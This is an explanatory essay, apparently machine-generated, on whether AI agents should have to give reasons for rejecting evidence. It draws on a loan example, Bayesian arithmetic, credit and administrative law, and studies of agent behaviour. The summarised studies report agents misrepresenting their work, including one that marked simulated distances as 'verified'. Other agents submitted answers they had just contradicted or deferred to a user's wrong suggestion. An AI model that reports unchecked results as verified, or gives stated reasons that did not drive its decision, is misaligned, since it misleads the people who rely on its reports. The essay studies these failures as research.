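# Should AI agents be required to give reasons when they reject evidence?

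## What it would mean to require reasons for rejecting evidence

A reasons duty is a legal or technical rule that requires a decision-maker to give reasons for a decision. Lenders in the United States owe this duty to applicants they refuse, and public authorities in the European Union owe it to people their decisions affect. Both duties developed around human clerks and officials. AI agents now do part of the same work. They gather evidence, set some of it aside and then act, often without reporting what they set aside or why. Requiring them to explain those rejections would extend the duty beyond the evidence used to justify a decision to include the evidence the agent rejected.

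An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and reading what they return. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes how a scientific agent splits a goal into subtasks, searches for information, runs software, inspects the intermediate results and changes its plan when they disappoint. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, define an agent more broadly, as an entity that can act on its environment to realise goals, conditional on its beliefs about that environment. If an agent's actions depend on its beliefs, they also depend on which documents it accepted as evidence, and the person who set the goal may see none of those choices.

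### The bakery's letter

A bakery applies for a loan. Its tax return shows low profits, but its accountant explains in a letter that they were due to a one-off purchase of equipment. The lender's AI agent reads the file and refuses the loan because profits are too low, without mentioning the letter.

The case is invented and somewhat ahead of common practice. In Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* (2026), an adviser at the accounting firm Baker Tilly says banks use AI mainly for routine work on loan files, such as refreshing a credit score or matching terms between documents. The adviser was discussing reserves for bad loans, not approvals. McKinsey's *The future is agentic* claims that banks can already assign groups of agents to whole credit-review workflows, though a consultancy's view is weak evidence of what lenders do. But the problem can arise without full automation.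 An agent that only summarises the file for a loan officer can leave out the letter, and the officer will then refuse the loan in good faith without having seen it.

The bakery receives the same refusal whatever the agent did with the letter. The agent may have overlooked it, so that the letter arrived but played no part in the decision, perhaps because the scan was unreadable. The agent may have discounted it, taking it into account but at less than face value, most likely because the bakery pays the accountant. Or the agent may have accepted every word but found the letter outweighed by other evidence, such as a string of missed rent payments.

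Each case calls for a different rule. An agent that overlooked the letter has no reason to report, and if it is required to give one, it will invent one. A duty to consider the evidence would help, with a log to show that the agent opened the file and got text out of it. Administrative law, the law that governs public authorities, already treats considering and explaining as separate obligations. In *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) place the consideration of all relevant facts under the prohibition of arbitrariness, and the giving of reasons under a separate "principle of motivation". If the agent discounted the letter, the rule should require it to state what is wrong with the source. If the agent judged that stronger evidence outweighed the letter, it should have to name that evidence, but it need not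 address the accountant's honesty.

Philosophers draw a distinction similar to the one between discounting and outweighing evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Defeasible Reasoning* summarises the work of John Pollock, who distinguished two kinds of consideration that can defeat an inference. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case. If a wall looks red, learning that all the light in the room is red undercuts the inference that the wall is red, without showing that it is some other colour. In the bakery example, the missed rent rebuts the case for a loan, and the accountant's fee undercuts the letter.

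### Discounting in numbers

Probability theory makes the difference exact. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so even odds are a 50% chance and odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance. Bayes' rule, the theorem that fixes how evidence should change a belief, then takes this form:

*odds after the letter = odds before the letter × (chance of such a letter if the business is sound ÷ chance of such a letter if it is not)*

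The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* entry explains that evidence affects the comparison only through this ratio.

Suppose the agent starts from even odds that the bakery is sound, and that a sound bakery would produce such a letter with probability 0.8 and an unsound one with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the letter raises the chance that the business is sound to 80%. The letter is weaker evidence if the agent also doubts the accountant. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a standard model in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one reports as if by flipping a coin. An unreliable accountant would therefore write the letter with probability 0.5 whether or not the bakery is sound, so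 the letter would carry no information. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the accountant is unreliable, the letter's average probability is 0.65 if the business is sound and 0.35 if it is not. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.9, and the letter raises the chance that the business is sound to only 65%.

The same model can account for biased sources. If the agent suspects that the accountant writes such letters for any client who asks, the uninformative letter has a probability of 1 whether or not its claim is true, and the result is even lower.

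| What the agent assumes about the letter | Chance of letter if sound | Chance of letter if not | Likelihood ratio | Chance the business is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 50% chance it is a coin flip | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 50% chance the accountant writes one for any client | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Certainly a coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 50% |

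Suppose the lender lends only when the chance is at least 70%. It would approve the loan if it took the letter at face value, but not with a 50% doubt about the accountant. The refusal therefore rests entirely on a claim about the accountant, and the lender would refuse only if its doubt exceeded one in three. A reason for discounting evidence is useful because it is a claim about a source that someone can dispute. The bakery can send the invoice for the equipment, or show that the accountant has no habit of writing such letters. It can't dispute "profits too low" in this way, because that is true and the bakery never denied it.

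Outweighing evidence is different, as the same arithmetic shows. Suppose the missed rent payments had already lowered the chance to 20% before the agent read the letter. Taken at full face value, the letter raises it to 50%, still short of 70%. The outcome is then the same whether or not the agent doubts the accountant, and if the agent gave those doubts as its reason, it would lead the bakery to argue the wrong point.

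In the model that Collins and colleagues describe, an unexpected claim also lowers trust in whoever makes it, and their experiments found that people do revise their trust this way. If the agent starts with the business at 20% and trust in the accountant at 50%, the favourable letter lowers that trust to 39%. The update is legitimate, but it is based on the rest of the file rather than on anything the agent knows about the accountant. "The accountant is unreliable" may then mean little more than "the accountant disagrees with the tax return". Requiring the agent to explain its doubt would make this clear.

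These calculations are a useful standard even if a lender's agent never runs them. Language models do depart from that standard. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved substantially towards advice from a source declared to be no better than chance.

### Explanation and justification

"Why did you reject the letter?" can be a request for an explanation, which states the cause of the decision, or for a justification, which gives grounds for accepting it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) concludes from this distinction that a justification can show why a decision is good without describing how anyone reached it. In the bakery's case, "the scan failed and the letter never reached the model" would be an explanation. "Our policy gives little weight to an applicant's own accountant unless an invoice supports the letter" would be a justification, and perhaps a decent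 one, even if the scan had failed and the policy played no part in the decision.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski 2026) argues that a refused borrower needs a justification. Górski wants the lender to set out the facts and the relevant rules, and to connect them in an argument that the applicant can follow and act on. Nobody expects a judge to report which neurons fired during deliberation, and a list of mathematical weights is no more useful to an applicant. A lender that relied on an outside score would have to do more than say so, just as a Polish court that hears an expert must do more than record that the expert decided.

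That is persuasive about weights and formulas, but less so about rejected evidence, because an applicant given a justification that did not produce the decision will fix the wrong thing. The bakery supplies the invoice that the policy calls for, the scanner fails again, and the second refusal is the same as the first. When an agent sets aside a letter, the applicant needs a justification good enough to argue with and some assurance that it produced the decision.

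Agents can produce justifications. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) recorded 108 passages across thirty runs in which an agent argued for leaving out doubtful marketing contacts. In one run, the agent excluded three records marked as consenting, because they had no consent date, and cited the legal provisions by name, although its prompt mentioned no legislation. The study treats these passages only as evidence of behaviour, because a justification that accompanies an act may not have caused it. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents that refused a work pairing because of one colleague mostly gave other reasons or none.

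### The parts of a reasons duty

Anyone drafting a duty to give reasons has to decide who owes it, what triggers it, what the reasons must include, when and to whom they must be given, who checks compliance, and what happens if the duty is breached. Existing laws differ considerably on these points.

The duty to give reasons could fall on the organisation that uses an agent or on the agent itself. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act creates a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, and it requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to provide that explanation. In the bakery's case that would be the lender, not the company that trained the model. Górski notes that consumer credit scoring falls outside Article 86 because a separate directive covers it. A technical rule could instead apply to the agent directly, by preventing it from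 finishing until it has filled in the required entry.

A duty to give reasons can have no effect if its trigger is badly chosen. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) discusses felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a ticked box recommending some low-risk defendants for alternatives to prison. Judges had to give written reasons only for sentences outside the guidelines range, and the state had widened that range to accommodate the recommendation, so they could follow or ignore it without giving reasons. For agents, a natural trigger is material evidence, meaning evidence that would change the outcome if the agent accepted it at face value. At even odds and a 70% threshold, the accountant's letter is material, but not when the missed rent is also counted. A duty with this trigger would therefore cover evidence that was overlooked or discounted, but mostly not evidence that was outweighed.

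Many current duties to give reasons are worded to cover the evidence that supports a decision. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) collects several examples. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that remove content or restrict accounts to state the facts they relied on. Where an Australian statute calls for written reasons, those reasons must include findings on the material questions of fact and refer to the evidence behind those findings. Read literally, neither rule would require anyone to mention rejected evidence such as the accountant's letter.

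A requirement to give reasons has to specify when they are written and who receives them. Reasons written at the time of the decision are harder to tailor to the dispute than reasons written after a complaint, so American courts distrust after-the-fact reasons when they review government agencies. The recipient may be the person affected, a supervisor, or both. Online platforms, for example, send their statements of reasons to the user and to a public database run by the European Commission.

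Brandes separates four questions about a record of reasons: whether it is complete, whether its answers are specific enough to use, whether they are true, and whether the decision was right. Software can confirm that every field is filled in, but only a reader can judge whether the answers are specific enough. Checking whether they are true takes evidence from outside the record, since a false record passes every mechanical check. EU courts also separate the quality of the reasons from whether the decision was right, treating missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect even where the decision might be lawful in substance. To be more than a request, a duty to give reasons needs some consequence for breaching it, which could be a fine, damages, or an order to decide again.

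### What reasons are for

Supporters of a duty to give reasons expect it to improve decisions, deter bias, expose errors, let people contest outcomes and give overseers something to inspect. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes the law has in requiring reasons: a better and more just decision, due process, respect for the human agency of both parties, and the authority of the decision-maker. They argue that giving reasons improves decisions largely through its effect on human decision-makers, who slow down, worry about their reputation and avoid outcomes that would be embarrassing to defend. These pressures don't affect a prediction machine, and in their view explaining its output would serve only the last purpose well, making refusals easier to accept without making them any better.

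The objection is strong against the hope that giving reasons will make an agent more careful, which needs to be tested on agents. It is weaker against the claim that reasons help correct errors. If the agent reports that it doubted the accountant, the bakery can answer that doubt whether or not the agent has a reputation to lose. And the lender's managers, who chose the agent, do have something to lose if its recorded reasons turn out to be absurd. But all these benefits require the stated reason to be the real one. A fluent but false reason is worse than no reason here, because the applicant uses up its one reply answering it.

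*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal concepts as a structural blueprint for problems of reliability and trust in AI systems, and two bodies of law have long required decision-makers to give reasons. One is credit law, which makes lenders name the factors behind an outcome. The United States has no general right to an explanation, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, but its credit statute and the regulation under it require specific reasons when a lender turns someone down. The other is administrative law, which makes government agencies answer the evidence against their decisions, subject to court review. The two could lead to very different explanations in the bakery's case. A lender could truthfully name low profits as a factor without mentioning the accountant's letter, while an agency that refused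 a grant on the same papers without answering the letter would risk having a court send the decision back.

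## How AI agents treat evidence against their conclusions

The bakery cannot tell whether the lender's agent overlooked the accountant's letter, discounted it or decided that other evidence outweighed it. Researchers often can, because they can read a full log of what an agent received, wrote and did next. In most of the failures they have found, the agent overlooked evidence against its conclusion. It received the evidence, never mentioned it and carried on, so it had no deliberate rejection to explain.

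*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines how agents that failed at long tasks treated contrary evidence. In 68 of the failed runs (72%), the log contained evidence of the agent's mistake before its effects showed. Agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 of those runs, and in another 19 they acknowledged it but continued unchanged. One agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. When agents did replan, they typically changed their next action but kept the belief behind the error, so the problem came back in another form. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents notice contrary evidence and recover.

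### Unused results in scientific work

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied both successful and failed runs by AI agents. They ran agents using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying the ions in a solution. For a sample of the logs (626, according to an appendix), Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement and so on, then drew an arrow wherever the text showed that one step had informed, tested or contradicted another. Evidence counted as unused if no arrow led from it to a later step. Human experts checked 25 logs and agreed with 95.7% of the labels.

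Agents left evidence unused in 68% of the logs. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra and queried a tool for every structure that fitted the formula. The tool returned twenty candidates, including the right one. The agent wrote that it had received them, then guessed structures one at a time without using the list.

The 68% is easy to overinterpret because a log counts even if only one result went unused, so an agent that runs more tests has more chances to be counted. That may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and made the most tool calls, had a rate of 81%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o and 35% for gpt-oss-120b. Another passage in the appendix gives 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o, so the figures for individual models are uncertain. Unused evidence also doesn't necessarily contradict anything. Annotators found a contradiction that the agent left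 unresolved in far fewer logs: 23% for Claude, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for gpt-oss-120b.

The study's other headline figure is that evidence against a hypothesis led to a revision in 26% of logs. This share includes logs in which nothing contradicted the agent, so it isn't the rate at which agents revised their views when contradicted. By model, the shares were 41%, 21% and 13%, each about equal to or higher than that model's share of logs with an unresolved contradiction. So once a contradiction appeared in an agent's written reasoning, the agent seems to have revised its view about as often as it kept it, but much more evidence never appeared there.

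In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 pressed on with its answer despite evidence against it. It simulated the spectrum of the molecule it favoured, an isopropyl ester, and saw a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester on the grounds that simulations "can have errors". The agent gave a reason for discounting the evidence, but the reason was bad. The six hydrogens follow from the molecule's structure, so the simulation being approximate does not explain them, and a chemist who read the stated reason would reject the answer.

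Ríos-García and colleagues blame the model rather than the scaffold, the software that prompts the model and runs its tools. In their statistical analysis of success at the task, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. The analysis did not measure use of evidence, but if the same held there, a lender could gain little by changing the software so that its agent had to answer contrary evidence. The analysis also compared only two simple scaffolds, neither designed to require such answers, and the annotated logs all came from one of them, ReAct, so it is still unclear whether a more demanding scaffold would help.

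### Solutions found and ignored

An agent might leave evidence unused because the evidence is subtle. To rule out that explanation, *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) planted the complete solution to a task where the agent would come across it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. On AppWorld, where agents do everyday chores in simulated apps, it was a command listed in the help text. The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that they had fine-tuned.

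Agents usually found the solution but often did not use it. On Terminal-Bench, they found it in 79–81% of runs and opened or ran it in 37–50%. On SWE-Bench Verified, they found it in 53–98% of runs and used it in 6–17%. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the help text offering "the complete solution to this task" in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%.

The researchers checked whether the agents had an innocent reason for not using the solution, such as suspecting a trap or thinking that using the file would be cheating. They took the runs in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 had seen the solution without using it, and had GLM-4.7 read what the agent wrote and did in the three turns after each sighting. GLM-4.7 found no run in which the agent voiced suspicion. In 0.2–4.9% of these runs, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent said it preferred its own approach. In 50–99.6%, it never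 mentioned the solution. In most of the rest, the agent mentioned it only in passing, as when one listed "solution" among the available apps and moved on to the phone app.

The researchers' other tests make it less likely that an agent avoided the file for a reason it didn't write down. gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of Terminal-Bench runs at its lowest reasoning setting and in 37% at its highest. If it had been avoiding the file without saying so, more reasoning should not have led it to use the file more often. When the researchers added a message as the agent found the file, asking it to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant, use rose from 37% to 53%. When they told it to run the file, it did so in 95% of runs.

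The planted solutions were consistent with what the agents believed, but the agents still passed them by because they were unexpected. When agents don't mention contrary evidence, bias against it may therefore have little to do with the omission, and a remedy aimed at bias could miss the cause.

### Where the reasoning fails

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built a test in which they knew what every piece of evidence implied. They simulated 60 organisms, each a network of 20 invented genes with three external signals and three measurable traits. Each organism had one hidden fault: a gene stuck high or low, or a signal stuck on. An agent could raise, lower or block genes, switch on signals and watch the traits change. It had to name the fault before it could try a cure. They tested seven models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1,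 GPT-5.1, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.

All seven models cured more organisms than they diagnosed. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but diagnosed 55% and 35% of them, respectively. An agent can cure an organism without diagnosing it because changing one gene may compensate for a fault in another. Judging these agents by their cures would therefore overstate how well they understood the evidence.

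In 43 of the organisms, at least one other fault would have produced the same initial symptoms as the true fault, but an available experiment could distinguish the two. Agents ran such an experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, but diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of those sessions. They had time to reconsider, since they ran a median of 16 more experiments after first seeing the evidence. In one session, an agent tested a gene in three ways, and each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in that gene. Fourteen experiments later, the agent concluded that the fault was in that gene.

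To find where the reasoning failed, the researchers cut 43 real logs short just before the diagnosis and gave them to all seven models with varying help. They also tested the models on single experiments.

| What the model had to work with | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One experiment, two rival faults and the result that each fault predicts | 97–100% |
| A full log, two rival faults and the results that each fault predicts | 88–100% |
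| A full log and two rival faults, without predictions | 51–74% |
| A full log alone | 37–77% |
| Its own live investigation of the same organisms | 9–58% |

The models stayed accurate when they had to find the decisive result in a log of about 22 experiments. Their accuracy fell when Gogleva and colleagues removed the predictions and the models had to work out what each fault would have produced. The weakest models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two faults. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison with logs from a different model.

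The predictions correspond to the two probabilities in the accountant's likelihood ratio. Given both predictions, the models drew the right conclusion almost every time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, they often failed. A lender could write some predictions in advance, describing what its staff would expect to see in the file of a sound business after a large one-off purchase, and in the file of a failing one. Asking the agent to write its own predictions is less promising, because the predictions that restored accuracy came from the simulator and were correct. An agent that can't work out what a hypothesis implies may write incorrect predictions.

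The models also made the opposite mistake of reading too much into evidence. When shown a single result that could not distinguish between two possible faults, they said so in only 30–53% of cases. They mostly chose the fault whose prediction was closer to the result, even though the difference was smaller than the measurement noise. Pressing such a model to respond to every piece of evidence would sometimes lead it to change its conclusion when the evidence does not support the change.

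Almost all correct diagnoses came from sessions in which the agent had both raised and lowered the true cause. Accuracy was 71% in those sessions and 4% in sessions where the agent had changed it in only one direction. Testing both directions may make the evidence easier to interpret, or agents may do so once they already suspect the right cause. Either way, the diagnosis depended partly on which evidence the agent looked for.

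### Evidence the agent never looks for

The psychologist Peter Wason studied this kind of search in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and let them test other triples to discover it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tested 8, 10, 12 would hear "yes" and learn little, because that triple fits both the guess and the real rule. Testing 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit the guess, would also get a "yes" and so refute the guess.

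*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a version of this game with up to 45 tests per rule. Five of the eleven configurations answered directly (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Qwen3), and six reasoned at length first (Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the same three Qwen3 models). For every 100 tests that agreed with their current guess, the configurations ran only 14 to 72 that contradicted it. They found the rule in 6–73% of games, and those that ran a larger share of contradicting tests tended to succeed more often.

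The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first was to take a property of the last triple and test the opposite. The second was to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Average success rose from 42% to 56% in the six configurations that reasoned first. The five that answered directly started at 19% and reached 25% with the instruction to test opposites, but dropped to 13% with the two-rule instruction. Tests that contradict the guess are also more useful in this game because its hidden rules are mostly broad. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, a test that fits the guess can refute it just as well.

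Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied a task closer to that of an agent reading a file. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events and gave agents tools to search and read them. In one experiment, an agent had to name the author of a work. Early first-hand records named the right author, and an equal number of later records named the wrong one. In half of the runs, the user also suggested a wrong author, said they weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. Xiao and Yu then used the log to see whether the agent's searches returned the contrary documents, whether it opened them, and what it answered.

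The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost because of the suggestion, and where most of the loss arose. The last two columns show how accuracy changed when the researchers added an instruction either to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis or to read at least one source for each candidate. They tried these instructions on six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Where the loss arose | Told to seek contrary evidence | Told to read both sides |
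|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | Searching | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | Searching | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | Opening documents | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | After opening them | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | After opening them | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | After opening them | Not tried | Not tried |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | – | −1.0 | −2.0 |
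| Claude Sonnet 5 | None detected | – | Not tried | Not tried |
| Claude Opus 5 | None detected | – | Not tried | Not tried |

The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses for a reliable comparison. Among the others, similar losses had different causes. GPT-5.6 Luna's searches returned a contrary document in 76% of runs without the suggestion but only 21% with it, largely because the model put the suggested name into 79% of its queries. MiniMax M2.5 opened a contrary document in most runs but still gave the wrong author in 45% of them.

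Telling agents to look for contrary evidence helped four of the six models, and it worked better than telling them to read both sides. It made no detectable difference to Sonnet 4.6, which had no loss to recover. MiniMax did worse with either instruction, although it opened contrary documents more often when told to look for contrary evidence. GLM-5 gained 30 points while opening almost no more contrary documents than before, so the instruction must have changed what it did with documents it was already reading. Xiao and Yu call these trials exploratory, but the results are a reason not to measure an agent's fairness by counting the documents it opens.

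An agent that resists a user's wrong suggestion may still be swayed by the order of its search results. Opus 5 was no less accurate when the user guessed wrong, but in a separate experiment it gave the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often when a document supporting that answer came first in the search results. It made this mistake only when it had not opened the document supporting the right answer. When the researchers put all the evidence into the prompt, the order of the documents had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models.

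The suggestion experiment may also measure deference to users as much as attachment to a hypothesis. When the agents formed their own first guess before searching, no model's accuracy fell detectably. The documents were only about 18 words long, much simpler than a loan file. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 differed enough on the same questions that none of these rates should be assumed to hold for an untested model.

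### When rejecting evidence is right

Agents also accept evidence that they should reject. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes a test that leaves a research task and all its truthful records unchanged but adds one ordinary-looking document that states a different answer. Success on the clean task was a poor predictor of success with the extra document, and agents did not reliably go back to the records when an easy answer was available. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 5,933 misleading documents and tested them on two open research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and on Gemini Deep Research. The agents could endorse the documents' false conclusions in their reports. Defences applied before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

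Similar weaknesses appear in simpler settings. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an earlier test, ClashEval, in which models gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one in a retrieved document more than 60% of the time, though less often when the error was more implausible. In the paper's own experiments, models used an automated scanner to look for security flaws in code. Whether they checked the scanner's evidence against the code depended on whether that evidence suggested the code was safe or unsafe.

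An agent that took every accountant's letter at face value would be easy to fool, so the aim can't be for agents to reject less evidence. Requiring reasons only for rejection could lead agents to accept doubtful documents, because acceptance would need no explanation. The remedy is to require reasons whenever sources conflict. An agent that accepts the planted document in *DRNOISE* would then have to explain why it rejected the truthful records.

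### What a duty to explain rejections would miss

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found 60 failed runs in which agents disregarded contrary evidence, and the agents acknowledged that evidence in only 19 of them. A duty to give reasons only when knowingly rejecting evidence could therefore have applied to fewer than a third of these runs. It would have applied to fewer than one in twenty of the runs in which Engländer and colleagues saw an agent pass over a planted solution. It would have applied to the isopropyl ester case, where the agent noticed the contradiction and gave a poor reason for dismissing it.

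If agents had to give reasons whenever they didn't accept material evidence, the requirement would also cover evidence they overlooked. But to tell which items are material, someone has to work out how the decision would have gone if the agent had accepted each one. The models in the gene-network study failed at a similar step, so an agent may be a poor judge of which items it must give reasons for.

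The rule could instead require an entry for every item the agent's tools return, so that the agent doesn't choose which items to record. Writing the entries might also make the agent notice more. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that agents did not explicitly revise their beliefs through planning alone, and proposes a protocol that ties each change of belief to a piece of evidence. The message asking gpt-oss-120b to reflect on what it had seen also had some effect, but the agent still used the planted solution in only about half of its runs. For GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, a complete list would often have included no contrary document, because their searches had not found one.

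## What lenders must tell people they refuse, and how the reasons are chosen

For fifty years, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons when they refuse credit, whether a loan officer or a formula made the decision. They must name what counted against the applicant, but they do not have to explain why evidence in the applicant's favour did not change the result.

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress first passed to stop lenders discriminating against women and later extended to race, age, religion and other grounds. A 1976 amendment added the requirement to give reasons. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a Federal Reserve guide from Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes the Senate report on the amendment. The report predicted that lenders would discriminate less if they knew they had to explain themselves,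 and that refused applicants would learn where they fell short, for example by having only recently changed jobs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes most of the rules under the Act, drew a third purpose from the same report in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Applicants could correct a lender that had acted on "misinformation or inadequate information", as the bakery would need to do.

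### From application to notice

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B contains the detailed rules. A lender must send a notice when it takes "adverse action". The Federal Reserve examiner Ammermann (2013) lists three kinds in *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*: refusing credit on roughly the terms requested, refusing to raise a credit limit, and closing an account or worsening its terms without doing the same to most similar accounts. The lender doesn't have to send a notice if the applicant accepts a counteroffer, or if the lender doesn't offer that type of loan.

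The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving all the information it normally considers. The notice must state what the lender did and either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Businesses have weaker rights. If a business has revenue of $1 million or less, the 30-day limit still applies, but the lender may refuse by telephone and may mention the right to reasons only on the application form. The lender must answer a larger business within a "reasonable time", and has to give reasons only if the business asks in writing within 60 days.

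If an application lacks information the lender needs, the lender can refuse it as incomplete or ask for what is missing. But a lender that had enough information to decide can't say it refused because the application was incomplete. This stops lenders from using missing paperwork as an excuse, but it could hurt the bakery. Suppose the agent couldn't read the scanned letter and refused the loan based on the tax return. The lender couldn't give "missing accountant's letter" as the reason, even though that would have prompted the bakery to send another copy.

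A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when someone makes an adverse decision based at least partly on a credit report. It binds employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders, but protects only consumers, so it would not help the bakery. They must give the consumer a notice naming the agency that supplied the report. The consumer can request a free copy within 60 days and dispute errors. If a credit score played a part, the notice must also give the score and the "key factors" that lowered it. It can list up to four factors, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit.

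Listing the key factors behind a credit score does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires the principal reasons for the lender's decision. As Ammermann points out, a lender might refuse someone because of their income or employment, which may have nothing to do with the score.

### Factors without explanations

Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, including the principal ones. A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed its internal standards or scored too low. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, so four has become the customary maximum. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system produced the refusal, the lender may name only factors in that system and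 must include every factor that was a principal reason, even one whose connection to credit risk the applicant would not see, such as the age of a car.

But a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". In the commentary's example, a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

Under these rules, the notice only partly shows what the bakery's lender did with the letter. If missed rent payments outweighed the letter, they were a principal reason and the lender must name them. If the agent overlooked the letter, "profitability" is an accurate reason, because the agent considered nothing else. If the agent discounted the letter, the lender will probably also give "profitability" as the reason, and the bakery will not be able to tell whether the agent overlooked the letter or discounted it.

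If the lender discounts the accountant's letter, the bakery could argue that the refusal notice is incomplete. In the earlier arithmetic, the lender's doubt about the accountant decided the outcome, so it was arguably a principal reason. Even if a court agreed, the lender could perhaps comply by adding the words "accountant's letter" to the notice, without saying whether the letter was illegible or unconvincing. Lenders come closer to reporting that they discounted evidence when they refuse an application because they could not verify something in it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, count such refusals among the cases that are simple to explain.

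The commentary distinguishes scoring systems from "judgmental" ones, and it is also unclear which of these an AI agent is. In a judgmental system, the reasons must relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. An agent that reads a whole file resembles a human reviewer more than a scoring formula, but it is not a person. A lender that uses both systems must take its reasons from the stage that the applicant failed, or from both stages if the score was borderline and a review decided the outcome. If the lender refuses the bakery on its score before anyone opens the letter, for example, the reasons must come from the scorecard alone.

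### Choosing reasons on a scorecard

A scorecard awards points for each factor in an application, and the lender approves applicants whose total reaches a passing score. A refused applicant has usually lost points on many factors, so the lender needs a way to decide which losses were the principal reasons. It has to measure each loss from some starting point, and the choice of starting point can change which reasons it selects.

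An invented scorecard has three factors: utilisation (the share of available credit in use), the age of the applicant's accounts, and late payments. More points mean lower risk. The applicant scores 15, 20 and 25, a total of 60. The table shows how far each score falls below three possible benchmarks: the maximum, the average for applicants who just passed, and the average for all applicants.

| Factor | Below the maximum | Below the average of those who just passed | Below the average of all applicants |
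|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 60 − 15 = 45 | 35 − 15 = 20 | 40 − 15 = 25 |
| Account age | 70 − 20 = **50** | 28 − 20 = 8 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Late payments | 55 − 25 = 30 | 48 − 25 = **23** | 44 − 25 = 19 |

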